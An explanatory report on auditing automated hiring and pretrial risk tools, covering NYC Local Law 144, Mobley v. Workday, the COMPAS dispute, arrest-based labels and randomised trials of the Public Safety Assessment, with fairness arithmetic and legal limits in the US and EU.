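Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by race and sex, using the same comparison as the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a very low one, subject to other laws. The auditor does not have to consider age or disability, or check whether the tool predicts performance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to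 interpret it.

For a tool that produces scores, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped distributions of scores, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it will interview 12.2% of group A and 7.8% of group B, a ratio of 0.64. The employer could therefore publish an acceptable audit even though its choice of whom to interview fails the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

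A vendor may also supply pooled data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not distinguish between pooled ratios and those for individual positions, so an audit can miss the kind of disparity they found.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Employers without published reports may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Most of the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The researchers suspected that employers with bad results kept them private, since lawyers may consider ignoring the law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit.

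In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched more widely and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though some of the others may have no jobs that the law covers. *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on 16 interviews with people who worked with the law, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits.

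The State Comptroller reached a similar conclusion about enforcement in December 2025. The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller also criticised how the agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

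Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still contain only selection ratios. These ratios can reveal a disparity, and publishing them lets outsiders question them. An employer that wants to know whether its tool is fair also needs ratios for each job at the cut-off it actually uses, and evidence that the scores predict performance.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California may decide whether a company that sells screening software is liable for the software's effects. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. Some rejections came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026).

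Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. In March 2026 she ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts have held that it does not. HR Dive (2026) describes the arguments. In June she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability (HCAMag, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

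The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers configure the tools and make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

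The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants can expect rejection with or without AI. The plaintiffs' figures for 2024 are more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. To find out whether the tools made a difference, someone would have to compare selection rates by group at the two sets of employers. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it. An employer that does not record which applicants its software scored, or has no lawful way to estimate their ages, would have the same trouble assessing its own tool.

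### Federal enforcement

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims in employment. An April 2025 executive order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The Commission had already deleted its guidance on assessing AI selection tools for adverse impact. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Commission was closing its remaining disparate impact complaints.

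Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can therefore still sue, and employers still have to defend tests that exclude one group more than another. Illinois and California have their own rules on automated hiring decisions, and EU requirements for hiring tools begin in December 2027.

Private lawsuits are a slow substitute for a regulator that can demand records. Applicants know only about their own rejections and usually cannot see selection rates until a judge orders the company to disclose data. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage.

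## Assessment in criminal justice

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. The law presumes the defendant innocent, so detention before trial needs a good reason. The judge can accept a promise to return to court, demand cash bail, add conditions such as drug testing, or keep the defendant in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk tools for such decisions.

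A judge's bail decision does not always show whether a defendant was detained. Some defendants pay bail and leave, while others stay in jail despite a release order because immigration authorities want to hold them. An assessor should therefore count days in jail as well as judges' orders.

### What the tool predicts

Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which was developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, and adds a flag if the risk of arrest for a violent crime is high. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, and do not include race or sex. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into a recommendation.

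| Prediction | What the records show | What the records leave out | Possible support or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | A warrant for missing a required court date | Whether the person fled or missed the bus | Reminders, rides, childcare |
| New arrest | An arrest or citation for an offence that can lead to jail | Offences without an arrest, and arrests of innocent people | Drug counselling, help finding work |
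| New violent arrest | The same, for a violent offence | Violence that nobody reported or police did not solve | Monitoring, a stay-away order |

State law determines which of these predictions a judge may consider. Imai, Jiang and colleagues noted in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that Arizona and Iowa told judges to weigh both new crime and missed hearings, while New York's statute concerned only missed hearings. A recommendation that combines all three predictions could lead a judge to rely on a risk that the law excludes.

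Violent arrests are also rare, which makes them hard to predict. In early data from Dane County, Wisconsin, about 6% of defendants had one. Suppose a tool identifies half of those defendants and wrongly flags 15% of the others. Among 1,000 defendants, it flags 30 who will have a violent arrest and 141 who will not, so only 18% of its flags are correct.

### Whether support would work better than detention

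A missed hearing usually leads to an arrest warrant, and then to days or weeks in jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that many people miss court because they have no transport. Forgetting is another common reason. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested clearer summons forms and text message reminders in New York City for people accused of low-level offences. These cut missed hearings by 13% to 21%.

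The PSA cannot show which defendants a reminder would help. A defendant who forgets appointments and one who cannot get time off work may have the same score, but a text reminder would help only the first.

Bail raises the same problem. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four types: those who would avoid rearrest with or without bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those whom bail would keep out of trouble, and those for whom it would backfire. If Y(0) is 1 for someone who would be rearrested without bail, then

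P(Y(0) = 1) = P(rearrested either way) + P(bail prevents rearrest).

A risk score estimates the probability that a defendant would be rearrested without bail. The benefit of bail depends instead on P(bail prevents rearrest) − P(bail causes rearrest). Suppose 30 of 100 defendants would be rearrested without bail, so the average risk is 30%. If bail would prevent 5 of those rearrests but cause 3 other defendants to be rearrested, setting bail for all 100 would reduce rearrests by only 2.

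Support will not stop someone who intends to flee or attack a witness, so a county still needs a way to decide whom to detain. But the county can offer reminders to everyone without scoring anyone. Mitchell and colleagues note that a fairness measure can show whether a court spreads its decisions evenly across groups, but not whether any of the available decisions is acceptable.

### The COMPAS dispute

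In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its journalists had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The table uses the counts from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), with a medium or high score counted as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
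|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score.

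Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and is now part of Equivant, analysed the same data. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias and argued that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Flagged defendants of either race had about the same chance of rearrest, at 63% and 59%.

Both sides had calculated correctly. The 805 Black defendants who were mistakenly flagged are 45% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, but 37% of those who were flagged. The corresponding figures for white defendants are 23% and 41%. Chouldechova's identity shows that an imperfect tool could not have satisfied both sides' standards, because the rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

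The data had a flaw that neither side noticed. ProPublica left out people it could not follow for two years unless they had already been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but the developer's measure, the share of flags that are correct, would fall from 61% to about 52% at the error rates ProPublica found for all defendants.

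The argument over race also drew attention away from whether courts should detain people based on a prediction at all, and from how often the tool was wrong overall. Larson and colleagues found that its predictions of violent crime were correct only 20% of the time.

### Using COMPAS records as a benchmark

After ProPublica published its COMPAS data, researchers began using it to test new fairness methods. The data became perhaps the most widely used in the field, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, although few researchers examined how ProPublica had assembled it.

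Bao and colleagues objected in 2021 that such tests treat a criminal justice problem as purely technical. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises their concerns. Rearrest is a doubtful measure of reoffending, and there is no reliable record to correct it against. Some defendants' race may be recorded wrongly, the inputs may reflect racial bias, and the people with known outcomes may not represent all defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this research, adds that the files do not clearly show who was in jail before trial. It also reports advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, because the results could mislead the public debate on risk tools.

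*Beyond Incompatibility* warns readers that the labels are unreliable but still uses the data to compare its method with an earlier one, which is reasonable. If a method equalises error rates on these files, that is evidence that its software works, but a county would learn almost nothing about its own defendants from the result.

### When arrest stands in for offending

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show who was arrested. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom reoffend once. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in group A and a quarter of those in group B.

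| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| Rearrested | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged by a tool that predicts arrest perfectly | 100 | 50 |
| True positive rate, judged by arrests | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by arrests | 0% | 0% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 50% | 25% |

A reoffender from group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one from group B, but an audit would not reveal this because the tool satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity on the records.

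Demographic parity would not fix this. Suppose the county flags 75 people from each group. In group A, it drops 25 people who would have been arrested, which leaves 37.5% of the reoffenders flagged. In group B, it has to add 25 people with no predicted arrest. If it picks them at random, about 4 will be reoffenders, and the other 21 may go to jail even though they would not have reoffended. The share of group B's reoffenders who are flagged rises only to 27%.

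The inputs can have the same fault. Among people who have committed four offences, those in group A have two past arrests on average and those in group B have one, so a tool that counts arrests will rate those in group A as riskier.

A local validation study that uses the same records will not reveal the problem. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tests, by race and sex, how well the PSA predicts missed hearings and new arrests in a South Dakota county. Such tests are worth doing, but they measure how well the scores predict arrest, not offending.

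### How far arrests misstate offending

The size and direction of the error depend on the offence. Police find most drug and traffic offences by looking for them, and there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these. Victims report many violent crimes, so police have less choice about whom to pursue.

*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared US arrests with a national survey that asks victims to describe their attackers. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault together, Black people made up 36% of offenders and 36% of those arrested. White people made up 44% of offenders and 39% of those arrested, a difference that was not statistically significant. When simple assault was included, white people made up 52% of offenders and 46% of those arrested, a statistically significant difference.

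Shares that are similar nationally can still differ greatly between places and offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
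|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |

White offenders had a higher arrest rate than Black offenders for every offence. Much of the gap came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each area arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the data from both areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points.

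Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or people in heavily policed areas may trust the police less and be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations and cover only crimes known to police. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

A tool trained on records from both Tennessee cities would tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis. Adjusting the tool on the assumption that arrests always exaggerate Black people's offending could make the error worse for robbery and assault, though it might help for drug offences.

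An assessor could respond by limiting the target to serious violence, where the national racial gap is small. However, serious violence is also the rarest outcome, so more of the flags would be wrong. A more modest change would be to drop arrests for drug and traffic offences, where police have the most discretion, from the target.

### How judges responded in Kentucky

A 2011 law required Kentucky's judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law took effect. Judges' bail decisions changed considerably at first, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased.

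Alex Albright's 2019 study compared bail decisions before and after the law that made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a tool can make judges more lenient. But Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. An assessor who tested only the tool would fall into the framing trap and miss this gap.

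Neither study was a randomised experiment, and the 2011 law also changed other parts of the criminal justice system, so the scores may account for only part of what happened after Kentucky adopted the law.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County offers better evidence on the scores themselves. In the first randomised trial of a risk tool in real bail hearings, clerks gave the court the PSA if the last digit of a case number was even and withheld it if the digit was odd. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. Decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations, as they did for defendants with a high new-arrest score of 5:

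| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no detectable effect on new arrests, which occurred in 28% of all cases with the PSA and 27% without it. The trial also found no significant effect on violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

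Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail rarely changed anyone's behaviour. They estimate that requiring cash bail instead of a signature would prevent misbehaviour by only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions would do little good.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would do better alone. When the judge did not see the PSA, the judge's decision differed from its recommendation in 30% of cases, and the recommendation was usually harsher. Showing the judge the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially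 for non-white defendants.

That comparison depends on how bad one considers each mistake. For missed hearings, the judge did better than the tool if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. For violent arrests, the judge did better even if an unnecessary order is only 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the tool.

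In Utah, the same tool was more lenient than the judges. Imai, Shin and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests from a trial in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges demanded cash in 80% of cases if they had not seen the PSA and in 72% if they had. A county therefore cannot tell from another county's trial whether a tool will reduce or increase detention. The county needs to run the tool on its own past cases and compare the recommendations with what its judges decided.

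Interviews help explain why scores have limited influence. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges described looking first at the charge and at whether the tool had flagged violence. One recalled giving the assessment "a glance" and being more interested in the individual risk factors. Others deferred to the recommendation in some cases, and some doubted the scores in domestic violence cases. An assessor should test the whole printout judges receive, since the list of past convictions may affect them more than the score.

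### The case for using a tool

Judges without a tool can also produce unequal results. GPL's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports that Black residents made up 5% of Dane County's population but 44% of referrals to its pretrial services between 2018 and 2020. They also had disproportionately high rates of arrest and detention. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the disparity judges caused. Black residents' risk assessments were disproportionately high too, so a tool might reproduce the disparity. But outsiders can check scores more easily than a judge's impressions, and in the bail simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others, a model reduced jailing without increasing crime.

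Some places have greatly reduced detention, though not necessarily because of a tool. In Harris County, Texas, over 60% of people arrested for misdemeanours in 2015 stayed in jail until their case ended. After the county stopped requiring cash bail for most misdemeanours, the share fell to about 10%, according to the Wilson Center's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*. Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that where jail populations fell after a jurisdiction adopted a tool, the tool's effect is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

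The Dane County trial found no harm from the PSA, so a county that already uses it has no urgent reason to stop. A county that is considering it should ask whether the money would do more good spent on reminders and rides. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the Dane County court would receive the PSA in all eligible custody cases from January 2020, four years before the trial's final results. With help from outside researchers, the county is now reviewing its decisions from first police contact to the end of a case.

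### Legal limits in the United States

US courts can rarely use race in a risk tool. Under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, a government that treats people differently by race must show that it has a compelling reason and no workable race-neutral alternative. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court granted relief to a man on death row after an expert testified that being Black made him more likely to be violent. Separate thresholds for Black and white defendants would face the same test, even if they were meant to equalise error rates.

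The law is less strict about using sex as a factor. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS at sentencing and accepted its use of sex to improve accuracy. However, judges cannot let the score determine the sentence, and they must receive written warnings about the tool's limits.

Unequal results alone rarely make a tool unconstitutional, because a defendant has to prove that the government intended to discriminate. The federal government retreated from disparate impact in 2025, which leaves defendants with even fewer ways to challenge a racial gap. OMB's memo on high-impact AI does not cover the state and county courts that handle most cases.

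Federal policy now also discourages release without cash bail, one of the alternatives to detention. In August 2025, an executive order directed the Justice Department to list places that had largely ended cash bail and directed agencies to identify federal funding they could withdraw from those places.

Courts can still change a tool in ways that do not depend on race, for example by limiting how long a defendant's past mistake counts against them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool that now ignores missed hearings after a set period.

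### Legal limits in Europe

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts. The Act classifies police tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk if they don't rely solely on profiling, and the duties for high-risk systems of this kind start in December 2027. A fixed points formula like the PSA might not count as AI under the Act.

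EU law on police and criminal justice data also prohibits profiling that discriminates based on sensitive data such as ethnicity. A tool can also disadvantage people because of where they live. Narayanan notes that UK police changed their Harm Assessment Risk Tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.
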